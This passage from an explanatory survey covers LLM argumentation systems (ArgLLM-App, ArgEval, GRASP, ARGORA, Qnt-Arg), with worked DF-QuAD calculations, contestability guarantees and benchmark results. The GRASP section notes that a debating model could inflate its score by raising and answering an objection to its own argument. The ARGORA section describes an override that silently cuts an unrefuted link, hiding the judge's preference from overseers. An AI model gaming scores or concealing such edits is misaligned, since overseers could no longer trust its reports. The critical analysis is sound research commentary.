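The third row suggests why, since an LLM's confidence in the claim without any arguments gives nearly the same accuracy as that confidence combined with arguments. The debate therefore contributed little in these tests, and most of the accuracy came from the LLM's initial confidence in the claim. GPT-4o, which was run only on the medical test, shows the same pattern. It scored 85 per cent when asked directly, 82 per cent by its confidence alone, 83 per cent with a rated claim and two arguments, and 74 per cent with a neutral claim and two arguments. Freedman and colleagues suspect that even powerful models had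 limited ability to write and rate arguments without special training.

The setting that makes the system more accurate, in which the LLM rates the claim itself, can also make verdicts harder to overturn by argument. Suppose the claim about ibuprofen starts at an LLM rating of 0.8 instead of at 0.5. Even if the user raises the stomach objection to the maximum of 1, the claim only falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, and the verdict is still "true". Further objections to the claim would not help, because the attackers' combined strength is already at its maximum. The user would have to weaken the supporting argument or lower the claim's own score, and the graph contains no reasons for that score.

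The choice of prompts affected accuracy about as much as the claim's score did. In a pilot test with two models, Freedman and colleagues combined three prompts for writing arguments with three for rating them. When the claim was rated, average accuracy ranged from 59 to 68 per cent, depending on the combination.

Better scoring methods may lead to different results. In *ART*, a later method for verifying claims, a judge LLM compares the arguments under a claim in pairs, as in a tournament, instead of rating each one separately. The results of these comparisons determine the claim's strength. In the paper's tests, ART clearly beat both direct questions and chain of thought.

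### What the guarantees cover

Freedman and colleagues wanted to prove that a user's changes have predictable results. They count the attacks on an argument's path to the claim, and call the argument *pro* if the number is even and *con* if it is odd. They then define two properties:

- *Base score contestability*: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
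- *Argument relation contestability*: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. The proof follows the effect of a changed base score along the path. Raising an argument's base score never weakens it. Each support on the path passes the change on in the same direction and each attack reverses it, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction unchanged. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its base score from 0, so the second property follows from the first.

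For example, someone might reply to the stomach objection that taking ibuprofen with food prevents the irritation. This reply is a pro argument because it attacks an objection to the claim. With a base score of 0.5, it lowers the objection's strength from 0.8 to 0.4, which raises the claim's strength from 0.45 to 0.65.

The properties hold only if the graph is a tree, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim. An argument with two paths can be pro along one and con along the other, like k in the previous section, which attacked both the claim and an objection to it. A system can keep the graph a tree by writing such an argument twice, but then users have to find both copies.

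In the software debate, the objection h, that the test notes and the code map are both out of date, attacks both c and d, so a tree needs a copy of h for each. If each copy has a base score of 0.5 and the claim starts at 0.8, the claim ends at 0.431. If a user refutes one copy, setting its score to 0, but misses the other, the claim rises only to 0.488 and the system still rejects it. Refuting the second copy as well restores the original 0.525.

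"Never lowers" also allows for no change at all. Suppose the LLM adds a second objection to ibuprofen, that the person is allergic to it, and scores this at 1. By DF-QuAD's formula the attackers then combine to

1 − (1 − 1)(1 − 0.8) = 1

and they would combine to 1 whatever the score of the stomach objection. The claim stands at 0.35, and a user who proves that the ulcer was a misdiagnosis and sets that objection to 0 will see no movement. Nor can any number of supporters rescue the claim, since at best they bring it back to 0.5, which is not above the threshold. If the person really is allergic, this is what one would want. If the LLM made the allergy up, the user has to dispute that particular argument.

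Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which require the claim's strength to change. Freedman and colleagues make an exception for claims already at 1. The exception should also cover arguments with a base score of 0, since attackers cannot lower them further. Under quadratic energy, withdrawing the stomach objection raises the claim's strength from 0.226 to 0.459, but the verdict is still "false".

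Neither property concerns whether the user is right. A user who raises the stomach objection because of a medical record will get the same 0.45 as one who raises it because of a rumour. In one published example, a user lowers an attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious, which changes a wrong "false" to a correct "true". In another, a user adds a supporting argument with the same result. Both examples show that the mechanism works when the user has spotted a real mistake. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested how often people spot such mistakes, and planned human evaluations for later.

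### What a faithful explanation leaves out

The graph for the ibuprofen claim has an advantage over chain of thought because it completely explains how 0.7 and 0.6 became 0.55.

But this explanation starts from the finished graph, so it does not cover why the LLM generated these two arguments rather than others, or why it gave one of them 0.7. The LLM might have rated the supporter highly because the argument is sound, because the sentence resembles many others in its training data, or because it already treated the claim as true. The graph and its faithful explanation would be the same in all three cases. The doubts about chain of thought therefore now apply to the scores instead of the answer.

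The scoring prompt influences the scores in a way that users do not see. It is worded to encourage the LLM to err on the side of caution and give moderate ratings when it is unsure, so a score of 0.6 may reflect the instructions as much as the argument. The LLM also generates its text with some randomness, so a second run on the same claim can produce different arguments and a different verdict, even though each run's explanation would be faithful to that run.

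A user who sees that an argument is false or irrelevant can contest it without knowing where it came from. The explanation helps much less when a score seems a little high or when the LLM left out an argument.

### ArgLLM-App

Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, turned the method into a public web application. Their example is the claim that Ukraine will join the European Union before 2030. The user sees the claim and the arguments as boxes, with coloured lines for attacks and supports, and can change the debate in several ways:

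- move a slider to change an argument's base score;
- press a button to add an attacker or a supporter to any argument;
- upload PDF documents for the LLM to use when it writes the arguments;
- type new information into a chat window, which the app can turn into attackers or supporters of the relevant arguments.

The app then recalculates the verdict. With sliders and buttons, users control what changes. The chat is easier to use, but the app determines which argument the new information relates to and whether it attacks or supports that argument, so users need to check that the result matches what they meant.

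Before starting, the user also chooses the rule (DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or Euler-based), one or two layers of arguments, and up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument. At the largest settings, the graph has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 arguments. Dejl and colleagues stopped at two layers to avoid overloading people, though 73 scores are already a lot to check.

Each slider also has less effect in a broad graph. Suppose the claim about ibuprofen starts at 0.5 and has four supporters at 0.7 and four attackers at 0.6. The supporters combine to 0.992 and the attackers to 0.974, which puts the claim at 0.509. If the user raises one attacker to 0.8, the claim falls only to 0.502. The same correction overturned the verdict in the small debate, but it makes almost no difference here because under DF-QuAD four moderately good arguments already have close to the maximum combined strength.

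The app handles one yes-or-no question at a time, for one user, and only with OpenAI models. Each correction applies only to the current debate. If the LLM gets a drug interaction wrong, a pharmacist can correct it, but the next person to ask will get a new debate that may contain the same mistake.

### From one case to a general rule

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, an attempt to make corrections last. The LLM writes the arguments once, for all future cases, and each argument has a condition that determines when it applies.

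The preparation starts from policy documents, such as clinical guidelines. An LLM reads them piece by piece and builds a hierarchy of the available options, with specific options under general ones and each linked to the passages that mention it. For every option, the LLM then writes a general argument graph, scores the arguments, and turns their conditions into a form that a program can check. It also lists and describes the facts the program will need about each case.

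For each case, an LLM extracts these facts from the description. An ordinary program then removes every argument whose condition is not met, along with any arguments beneath it. DF-QuAD scores what remains, giving each option a score that determines its rank.

The main example concerns glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The general graph for surgical removal starts at 0.5 and has four arguments:

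| Argument | Role | Score | Applies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients live longer after complete removal than after partial removal or a biopsy | supports | 0.8 | removal is safe and the performance score is at least 70 |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | supports | 0.8 | removal is safe |
| Where surgery is not safe, doctors should take a biopsy instead | attacks | 0.88 | the tumour involves a critical structure, or the performance score is 49 or less |
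| In older patients, trials have not found that surgery prolongs survival | attacks | 0.7 | the patient is 65 or older |

The Karnofsky performance score measures from 0 to 100 how well a patient copes with everyday life. One patient is 85 years old, with a score of 90 and a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The tumour can't be removed safely, so both supporters drop out and both attackers stay. The attackers have a combined strength of 0.964, and surgery scores 0.02. For a 50-year-old with the same performance score and an operable tumour in the frontal lobe, only the supporters apply, and the same graph gives surgery 0.98. For a 75-year-old who is otherwise like the second patient, the argument about age applies again, and surgery scores 0.63.

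A user can correct the facts extracted for one patient, which affects only that patient. Changes to the option map, the general graphs or the descriptions of the facts carry over to later cases. Dejl and colleagues call this *global contestability*. They define a method as globally contestable if contesting one case can produce an updated method that performs better on other cases of the same kind. This requires only that improvement be possible, so a method may meet the definition even if many of the corrections people actually make are harmful.

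### The glioblastoma experiment

The LLM found 179 treatment options in four clinical guidelines, and Dejl and colleagues kept the nine most common single treatments. With an oncologist's help, they created 360 fictional patients by combining four ages, five performance scores, three tumour locations, three results of a genetic test and two sexes. A program whose rules the oncologist had reviewed labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels.

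The main measure was the share of scores that matched their labels. A recommended treatment had to score between 0.5 and 1, a possible one between 0.25 and 0.75, and an unsuitable one between 0 and 0.5. The ranges overlap to allow for uncertainty in medicine. A score of exactly 0.5 fits all three, so a system could do very well on this measure by giving every treatment that score. Dejl and colleagues therefore also measured how well each ranking agreed with the labels.

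They compared eight versions of ArgEval with an LLM that scored each treatment directly and with argumentative LLMs that wrote a new graph for every patient and treatment. The table gives the share of matching labels for two LLMs and the amount of text they generated, in millions of tokens (roughly, word fragments).

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scores each treatment | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
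| New graph for each patient and treatment | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, before any correction | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

The best version of ArgEval had the highest match rate before any correction, and it needed much less computation because the LLM only has to extract the facts for each new patient. But ArgEval's match rate varied enormously. Dejl and colleagues think this is because any flaw in the general graphs affects all the cases that follow. An argumentative LLM writes a new graph for each patient, so a bad graph affects only that patient.

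The versions in which the LLM also rated the treatment did worse than the neutral ones in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 32 percentage points. Such ratings had helped with true-or-false claims. They probably hurt here because ArgEval's LLM rates a treatment before it receives any information about the patient, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for an 85-year-old.

### One correction and its reach

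To test contestation, Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval with a middling match rate of 80.1 per cent and corrected its advice for the 85-year-old with the tumour in the thalamus. This version had rightly ranked a shorter course of radiotherapy first, with a score of 0.99. But it scored surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy, both unsuitable, at 0.51 each, above temozolomide, a suitable chemotherapy drug, at 0.50.

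The surgery problem arose because the LLM that extracted the facts lacked the knowledge that a tumour in the thalamus rules out safe removal. The general graph already had the right objections. The researchers added the missing knowledge to the description of the fact, and the score for surgery fell to 0.02.

For the longer course of radiotherapy, they changed the scores of all six arguments. They lowered the four supporting arguments from between 0.87 and 0.93 to 0.75, and raised the two attacking arguments from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. These changes lowered the treatment's score from 0.515 to just under 0.5, enough to put it behind temozolomide.

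With both corrections, the match rate over all 360 patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent, or about 250 more matching labels, which is level with asking the same LLM directly. The agreement between rankings also rose, from 0.965 to 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the best result for this LLM. This is a large gain from a single case, but the set of patients favoured it. A third of them had tumours in the thalamus and another third in the brainstem, which the new descriptions also mention. In a real clinic, a correction about the thalamus would apply to far fewer people. The researchers also knew the right answers, and they have not yet studied how clinicians would use the system.

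The first correction is more convincing than the second because it adds a medical fact that anybody can check. The second reduces four different scores to the same round number, apparently because this puts the treatment on the desired side of 0.5. It may well be an improvement, since the shorter course usually suits elderly patients better and the attacking arguments already included that point. But somebody who wanted the opposite ranking could have changed the scores in the same way.

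A bad correction would spread just as far. Suppose a doctor who has seen an operation on an elderly patient go badly raises the score of the age argument in the surgery graph from 0.7 to 0.97. For the 75-year-old with the operable tumour, surgery falls from 0.63 to 0.495 and is no longer above 0.5. If removal counts as safe for all frontal-lobe tumours, the same happens to 36 of the 360 patients: everyone aged 75 or 85 with such a tumour and a performance score of at least 50. In ArgLLM-App, the doctor's mistake would have affected only one verdict.

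Testing the old and new versions on earlier cases would reveal the damage before any patient received the advice. Dejl and colleagues did this to measure their improvement. But this test requires reliable labels, and an organisation that had them for every kind of case would need the system less.

The small margins are a further concern. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for systems that rank several options and show the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. Monotonicity extends the guarantee about direction to rankings, so new evidence for an option should never lower its position. Contestability requires that users can challenge the evidence, the scores and the ranking. Robustness requires that small variations in the evidence do not cause large reversals. Yin and colleagues report that several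 common rules satisfy monotonicity, but that it is unclear whether any of them ensures robust rankings. Robustness and contestability can also conflict. If options score 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50, a user can easily correct their order, but a slightly different rating by the LLM can also change it.

### Who decides whether an objection succeeds

ArgLLM-App accepts any score the user enters. This is reasonable for a private question about back pain, but a bank could not let applicants raise their own scores. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a system needs for other people to be able to dispute its decisions. The system must explain its decisions and be able to correct any problem that a challenger successfully raises. The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, must give grounds for the challenge. The two sides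 must also be able to interact, because a single explanation leaves no room for follow-up questions.

Their example is a bank that gives loans only to people in continuous employment, and counts employment as continuous only if there were no career breaks. An applicant who has taken a break gets a refusal, which people can contest at three levels:

| What they contest | Possible grounds |
|---|---|
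| The decision | The employer encouraged the break for training |
| The reasoning in this case | It penalises the applicant for taking parental leave |
| The model as a whole | Its definition of continuous employment is biased |

An applicant can dispute a refusal without an explanation, but challenging the reasoning or the rule behind it requires one. An explanation that only lists "career breaks" as the decisive factor helps the applicant less than one that states the rule. ArgLLM-App lets users challenge the decision and the reasoning. ArgEval also lets them challenge the rule, as a regulator might do without having a particular applicant in mind.

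Leofante and colleagues think that formal argumentation is uniquely suited to contestable AI because it already has methods for each part. Dispute trees and the measures of single attacks can explain a decision, there is a large literature on revising argument graphs, and formal dialogues can organise the exchange. This is a good case for argumentation as a common framework, but it doesn't show that contestable AI needs it. The bank's model consists of three ordinary rules, and people can challenge it at every level without drawing a graph. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for their claim will have to come from working systems, and that combining the existing methods will take considerable engineering.

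*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) starts from the organisation that makes the decision. An explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification shows that it was acceptable under the rules that bind the organisation. A bank might explain a refusal by saying that it considered the applicant's age, but under anti-discrimination law that would not justify the refusal. The bank would have to show how the decision follows from its policy, for instance that applicants must be of legal age and that the loan must end before they retire.

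In their proposal, a representative of the organisation and the person affected take turns putting forward arguments, and nobody needs to look inside the AI system. The representative might begin by asserting, without a reason, that the bank should refuse a youth loan. Once the applicant disputes this, the representative has to give a reason, such as that the applicant is over 18. The applicant replies that there is an exception for unemployed people under 25. The representative answers with an identity card that gives the applicant's age as 26. If the applicant can show that the system misread the card, the dispute continues; otherwise the appeal fails. Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses, and the outcome can oblige the organisation to act, for example by changing the decision.

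Dignum and colleagues list several kinds of objection that an applicant could raise in such a dialogue. The bank may have got its facts wrong, applied the wrong rule, treated adult children as dependants, or approved someone else in the same circumstances. Most of these would be hard to express by moving a slider. The applicant's objection also has to defeat the bank's argument, so wanting a different result is not enough.

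The drawback is that the organisation has a great deal of control. For a computer to arbitrate, the organisation must draw up a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows, and an applicant cannot raise a complaint that is not on the list. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people should be able to contest and audit the list too. They would probably have to do this outside the dialogue, much as a citizen who disagrees with one of the Dutch police's 43 rules has to raise it with somebody outside the chat.

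Such a procedure seems worthwhile for a shared system like ArgEval, despite its drawbacks. A hospital that asked for a justification before changing a general graph could quickly accept the correction about the thalamus. It would want to know more about the six new scores for radiotherapy, and it would have a chance to stop the doctor who had seen one operation go badly from changing the graph.

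## GRASP, ARGORA and Qnt-Arg, and how reliable computed verdicts are

A hospital that asks for a justification before changing a general graph assumes that the graph usually gives good advice. Three systems from 2026, GRASP, ARGORA and Qnt-Arg, came with large tests that help to judge how reliable computed verdicts are.

A verdict can be reliable in two senses. It is *reproducible* if someone who repeats the procedure, possibly with a different LLM, gets the same verdict. It is *correct* if the claim is as the verdict describes it. A reproducible verdict can still be wrong, as it could be if a rule ranked arguments alphabetically. Reproducibility matters because when two LLMs lead to opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one verdict is wrong. This can happen even though a formal rule always gives the same result for the same graph, because two LLMs may produce different graphs.

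### How GRASP ranks arguments

When several LLMs read a whole debate and rank its arguments by strength, their rankings often differ widely. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) instead asks an LLM to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly one argument attacks another. The LLM does this for every ordered pair of arguments, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a ranking. A debate with 20 arguments needs 380 scores.

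The rule gives each argument j a strength s_j that satisfies

s_j = (1 + β Σ D_kj s_k) / (1 + α Σ W_ij s_i)

Here W_ij is the score for the attack of i on j, so the bottom of the fraction grows with the strength of j's attackers. D_kj measures how much k defends j. By default it is the sum of W_ki × W_ij over every argument i, so k defends j by attacking j's attackers. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program recalculates all the strengths until they stop changing. The experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.6, and in each round moved every strength 90 per cent of the way to its new value. Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle to a single result if α and β are small enough. Their settings are usually above that limit, but the strengths still settled for all their artificial test graphs.

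GRASP needs no base scores, which removes one of the most subjective inputs. In the software debate, with every attack at 1, the arguments c, d and f stay at 1, b falls to 0.33 and e to 0.5. The claim a ends at

(1 + 0.6 × 3) / (1 + 0.33 + 0.5) ≈ 1.53

This puts a above c, d and f, which nobody attacked, because each reply counts twice. It weakens an objection and also adds directly to the strength of the argument it defends. At these settings, a claim with one objection and one reply ends at 1.07, while an unchallenged claim stays at 1. A debater could therefore gain by raising an objection to its own argument and then answering it. This would not work under DF-QuAD, because no argument can rise above its base score in a graph with only attacks.

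### What the six judges agreed on

Misra and colleagues had five LLMs write 7,000 arguments on 50 motions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies. Some debates had 40 arguments written independently, and others had 20 arguments written over ten turns. Six different LLMs then acted as judges. The researchers measured agreement between judges with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

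| Method | Independent arguments | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rank the arguments directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Judges rank directly, with a definition of structural strength | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 |
| GRASP with rescaled attack scores | 0.604 | 0.607 |

For the independent arguments, two judges put about 67 per cent of pairs in the same order when they ranked directly, and about 81 per cent with GRASP. The improvement is smaller at the top of the ranking, which matters most for deciding what a debate has established. Even with GRASP, two judges agreed on only about half of their three strongest arguments.

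Most of the improvement probably has little to do with how arguments defend one another. GRASP's rankings are close to those produced by adding up the attack scores against each argument and putting the least attacked first. The rescaled version matches that simple ranking almost perfectly, and its judges agree nearly as much. An argument's total combines 19 or 39 separate scores, so the judges' differences over single attacks may partly cancel out. Defence did matter on small artificial graphs, where switching it off raised the share of violated ranking conditions from 0.3 to 7.1 per cent. However, Misra and colleagues derived those conditions from their own definition of strength.

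Agreement does not show that the judges' attack scores are right. To check the scores, Misra and colleagues took 152 points from the debating website iDebate, each with a counterpoint written by a person. The LLMs gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for the other arguments on the same page. But the intended counterpoint got the highest score for only 23 per cent of the points, though some of the other arguments may also have been good objections.

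Another test used 6,967 online debates in which people had voted on which side was more convincing. Adding up GRASP's scores for each side identified the winner 49.3 per cent of the time. Always choosing the side against the motion would have been right in about 59 per cent of these debates. The correlation between GRASP's scores and the size of the win was −0.009.

Misra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRASP measures how well an argument withstands attack rather than how persuasive it is. The result fits that reading, but a score that measured nothing of value would also have failed to predict the votes. Poor graphs could also explain the failure, since RoBERTa, an older language model, built them for this test instead of the six LLMs. Comparing the scores with people's judgements of how well each argument had been defended would be more informative, but the researchers acknowledge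 that they have little such evidence.

### When the reply is itself defeated

GRASP includes a yes-or-no test that Misra and colleagues call *structural sufficiency*. An argument passes if each of its attackers is itself attacked by at least one argument in the graph. The test does not check whether those counterattacks survive.

Suppose the software debate also contains h, the objection that defeats both c and d, so the grounded rule rejects the claim. The claim still passes the sufficiency test, because c and d still attack b, and f attacks e. The grounded rule avoids this mistake by counting a reply only after accepting it. The sufficiency test is even more lenient than admissibility, which requires the defending arguments to be defended too.

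GRASP's numerical rule takes the defeat into account. Adding h lowers the score of the claim, a, from 1.53 to 0.85 and raises that of the objection, b, from 0.33 to 1.10, so the objection now ranks above the claim. But the rule only ranks arguments and has no threshold for acceptance, so anyone who needs a yes or a no would have to choose a threshold or use a rule such as the grounded one. The sufficiency test is a poor substitute for either, since it would approve the software release even after both answers to the payments objection had been defeated.

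### How ARGORA turns an exchange into graphs

GRASP starts from existing arguments. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has several LLMs discuss a question and uses a formal rule to choose among their answers.

1. One LLM, the orchestrator, works out what the question requires and gives each of the other LLMs, the experts, a specialist role.
2. Each expert answers without seeing the other answers. Every distinct answer becomes the claim in a graph of its own.
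3. All the experts state whether they agree with each answer and why. Their reasons become supporters or attackers of that answer.
4. The experts review one another's reasons, which adds a second layer of supporters and attackers.
5. An expert whose reason has been criticised can reply, and the reply attacks the criticism.
6. The orchestrator rates every argument, including the answers themselves, for relevance, evidence and logic. The average of the three ratings is the base score.
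7. A gradual rule, DF-QuAD by default, calculates the final strengths, and the strongest answer wins.

Before adding arguments to a graph, ARGORA drops those whose text is too similar to text already in the graph. Without this filter, several versions of one point could push an argument's strength close to its maximum. But the filter might also drop a valid reply that repeats much of the wording of the criticism it answers. Readers of the finished graph would then see the criticism without the reply and could not tell that anyone had answered it.

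ARGORA tests an argument's effect by cutting the link from that argument to its target and running the rule again, which is the removal test applied earlier to the software debate. Any argument that affects the answer only through the one being tested also loses its effect. Because several answers compete, Jin and colleagues also look for links whose removal would make a different answer win. If there are none, the outcome did not depend on any single link.

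They also separate what an answer owes to its base score from what it owes to the arguments, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Base score | Final strength | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 | +0.16 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.52 | +0.07 |

Answer 2 starts 0.17 behind answer 3 and finishes 0.02 ahead, so the arguments improved its position relative to answer 3 by 0.19. Readers can use this figure to see whether the debate made a difference. However, the arguments' effect depends partly on the starting score. Under DF-QuAD, the arguments that raise answer 2 by 0.16 would raise an answer that started at 0.70 by only about 0.11, because supporting arguments add a fraction of the gap between the starting score and 1.

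Unlike GRASP's main experiment, ARGORA's tests used questions with known answers. Three experts running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, discussed each of the 2,454 questions, which came mostly from science, medicine, common misconceptions and logic puzzles. On the misconception questions, ARGORA scored 88.2 per cent, against 82.4 per cent for a majority vote over three separate step-by-step answers. On graduate-level science, it scored 45.0 per cent, slightly below the vote's 45.9. These figures exclude a later correction step, in which a separate judge can override the result.

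Jin and colleagues also compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer that won once the arguments were taken into account. Across all seven question sets, the arguments turned 84 wrong answers into right ones and 56 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 28 answers, or about one percentage point. Two in five of these changes were therefore for the worse. In each of those 56 cases, ARGORA could faithfully explain how the right answer lost.

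The choice of rule also affected the balance. On the science questions, DF-QuAD corrected 12 answers and spoiled 10 correct ones, while quadratic energy corrected 15 and spoiled 6 on the same graphs. Jin and colleagues could identify the better rule only because they had the correct answers, so they do not treat its results as what a user could expect in practice.

### When a judge overrides the graph

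ARGORA can override the answer that the rule computes. The orchestrator also acts as a separate judge. It reads the answers and a shortened transcript, but not the graphs or scores, and states its confidence in each answer. ARGORA converts the judge's confidences and the computed strengths into percentage shares. If the judge favours a different answer, and the judge's share for that answer is at least as large as the graph's share for the computed winner, ARGORA considers an override.

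It then looks for a single link whose removal would make the judge's answer win. If several links qualify, it chooses the one that brings the graph's shares closest to the judge's, with a small penalty for changing the other strengths. It applies the override only if removing the link makes the graph match the judge better than before, even after counting the penalty.

Suppose ARGORA is choosing between releasing the software and delaying it. "Release" has the graph of the software debate and a strength of 0.525. "Delay" has no arguments attached and a strength of 0.48. The graph's shares are therefore 52 and 48 per cent, while the judge gives 33 per cent to release and 67 to delay. These cuts would make delay win:

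| Link removed | Strength of "release" | Graph's shares, release and delay |
|---|---|---|
| c on b | 0.45 | 48% and 52% |
| d on b | 0.45 | 48% and 52% |
| f on e | 0.35 | 42% and 58% |

With the settings used in the experiments, ARGORA would remove f's attack on e and recommend a delay. But nobody in the debate has refuted f, the argument that the earlier outage had another cause. An engineer who saw only the altered graph would reasonably think that f had failed.

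The altered graph still accurately records the last calculation, since its strengths produce the verdict. However, the link is missing because the judge preferred a delay, and the graph contains no reasons for that preference. A full explanation would have to state that the judge disagreed with the computed verdict and that the system cut this link to make the two agree. A careful reader can find this out from ARGORA's technical report, which records the override and the link it cut. The judge is also less independent than it may appear, because the same LLM assigned the base scores.

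The overrides barely changed accuracy. The judge and the graph favoured different answers on 136 of the 2,454 questions, and with DF-QuAD the overrides produced a net gain of two correct answers. In a smaller test with GPT-5 mini, they produced a net loss of one correct answer in 1,454 questions. It therefore seems better to leave the graph unedited and show the reader that the judge disagreed, so that an engineer could look into the disagreement.

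### Qnt-Arg and the claim's starting score

Han and colleagues designed Qnt-Arg to predict the outcomes of real debates from their transcripts. For each speaker, an LLM writes an argument from that speaker's point of view, either for or against a claim such as "the petitioner wins". In a deeper version, the LLM also writes one supporting and one attacking argument for each speaker, each of which can target any of the first arguments. The LLM rates how sound each argument is, which gives its base score, and separately rates how well it bears on its target, which gives the edge weight.

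The claim's base score comes from a *decision model*, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength, and the prediction is "true" if that strength is 0.5 or above. Han and colleagues compared several methods on 2,186 claims from six collections of debates, after removing any passage that revealed the result.

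| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argumentative LLM, one layer of arguments | 65.69% |
| Argumentative LLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| LLM asked directly | 74.38% |
| Majority vote over five LLM answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model asked directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5, one combined rating per argument | 72.37% |

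The argumentative LLMs did much worse than asking the question directly. They also started the claim at 0.5 and used a single rating for each argument, so the fairest comparison is with the last row, where Qnt-Arg is still almost eight points ahead. Writing arguments for the people who spoke seems to work better than asking an LLM for general arguments for and against.

With a neutral start, Qnt-Arg is less accurate than the decision model alone. The full version beats the decision model by 1.42 points, or 31 claims out of 2,186. The arguments therefore add some accuracy, but a reader of the graph could easily overestimate how much. The decision model alone achieves most of the accuracy, and its score enters the graph as a single number without any reasons.

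The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. On claims where the model was at least 80 per cent confident in either direction, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of the model's errors and introduced 33 new ones. The net gain on the remaining claims must therefore have been 39 corrections. A system could use the debate only for uncertain claims, but a new test would have to confirm that this works.

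Accuracy also fell, to 75.07 per cent, when an LLM replaced the formal calculation and gave the answer itself from the same graph, ratings and starting score. This is good evidence for using a formal rule for the final step, at least for predicting debates.

### Two attacks that change one verdict

Han and colleagues illustrate Qnt-Arg with a public debate on accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The claim is that the side in favour wins more new supporters from the audience than the side against. The decision model gives this claim a score of 0.385. Two of the arguments against the claim rely on emotional appeals by speakers. Two others attack these arguments on the grounds that moving anecdotes prove little about causes and mostly strengthen the views of people who already oppose drugs.

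If those two attacks have a weight of 0, the claim ends at 0.4918 and the prediction is "false". With their actual weights, it ends at 0.5261 and the prediction is "true", which is correct. Support for the side in favour rose by 19 percentage points, while support for the other side fell by 4.

The DF-QuAD formula shows how much the result depends on the starting score. Solving it for the supporters' lead over the attackers gives (0.4918 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 0.174 without the two attacks and (0.5261 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 0.229 with them. These leads do not depend on the claim's starting score, so one can try others.

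| Starting score of the claim | Without the two attacks | With the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.350 | 0.463, false | 0.499, false |
| 0.385 | 0.492, false | 0.526, true |
| 0.400 | 0.504, true | 0.538, true |
| 0.500 | 0.587, true | 0.615, true |

The two attacks decide the verdict only if the claim's starting value is between about 0.351 and 0.395. With a neutral starting value, the prediction would be "true" even without them. An explanation that the attacks changed the verdict is therefore accurate, but it is misleading if it leaves out the starting value of 0.385. Someone who wanted to contest the prediction would need to know why the decision model produced that value, and the graph doesn't show this.

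### Predicting a winner and finding the truth

Qnt-Arg's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts people's decisions. This table shows what counts as a correct answer in each collection and the results for the two-layer version.

| Collection | What the label records | Decision model | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | whether a reply changed the original poster's view | 70.28% | 70.88% |
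| DebateArt | whether the side in favour won | 77.66% | 76.60% |
| CEDAR | whether the affirmative side won | 66.46% | 67.89% |
| IQ2 | whether the side in favour gained more audience support | 60.00% | 60.00% |
| Supreme Court | whether the petitioner won | 76.60% | 81.00% |
| Wikipedia deletions | whether editors chose to keep, delete, merge or redirect a page | 97.80% | 97.80% |

About 22 of the 31 extra correct predictions come from the court cases. A court's ruling settles who won, but the judges may have misread the facts, and a false argument can persuade an audience. Suppose the audience for the software debate wrongly believed that the change could not reach the payment module. The side that called the change safe would be labelled the winner. Scoring against that label would penalise a system that detected the danger and rejected the claim, and reward one that shared the audience's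 mistake. People who oversee such a debate between AI systems usually want to know whether the change is safe, so success at predicting winners gives them limited reassurance.

Han and colleagues also tested their methods on factual claims, using evidence retrieved from the web. These are the results with ten passages per claim. In these tests, Qnt-Arg used quadratic energy and a different decision model.

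| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM asked directly, no evidence | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| Decision model with the evidence | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| Qnt-Arg with the evidence | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |

Qnt-Arg was less accurate than the decision model on all three sets, and also when each claim came with only five passages. It was built for debates between speakers, which may partly explain the gap. Still, on the claims whose labels most closely reflect the truth, calculating the verdict from a graph of arguments gave worse results than asking a model directly.

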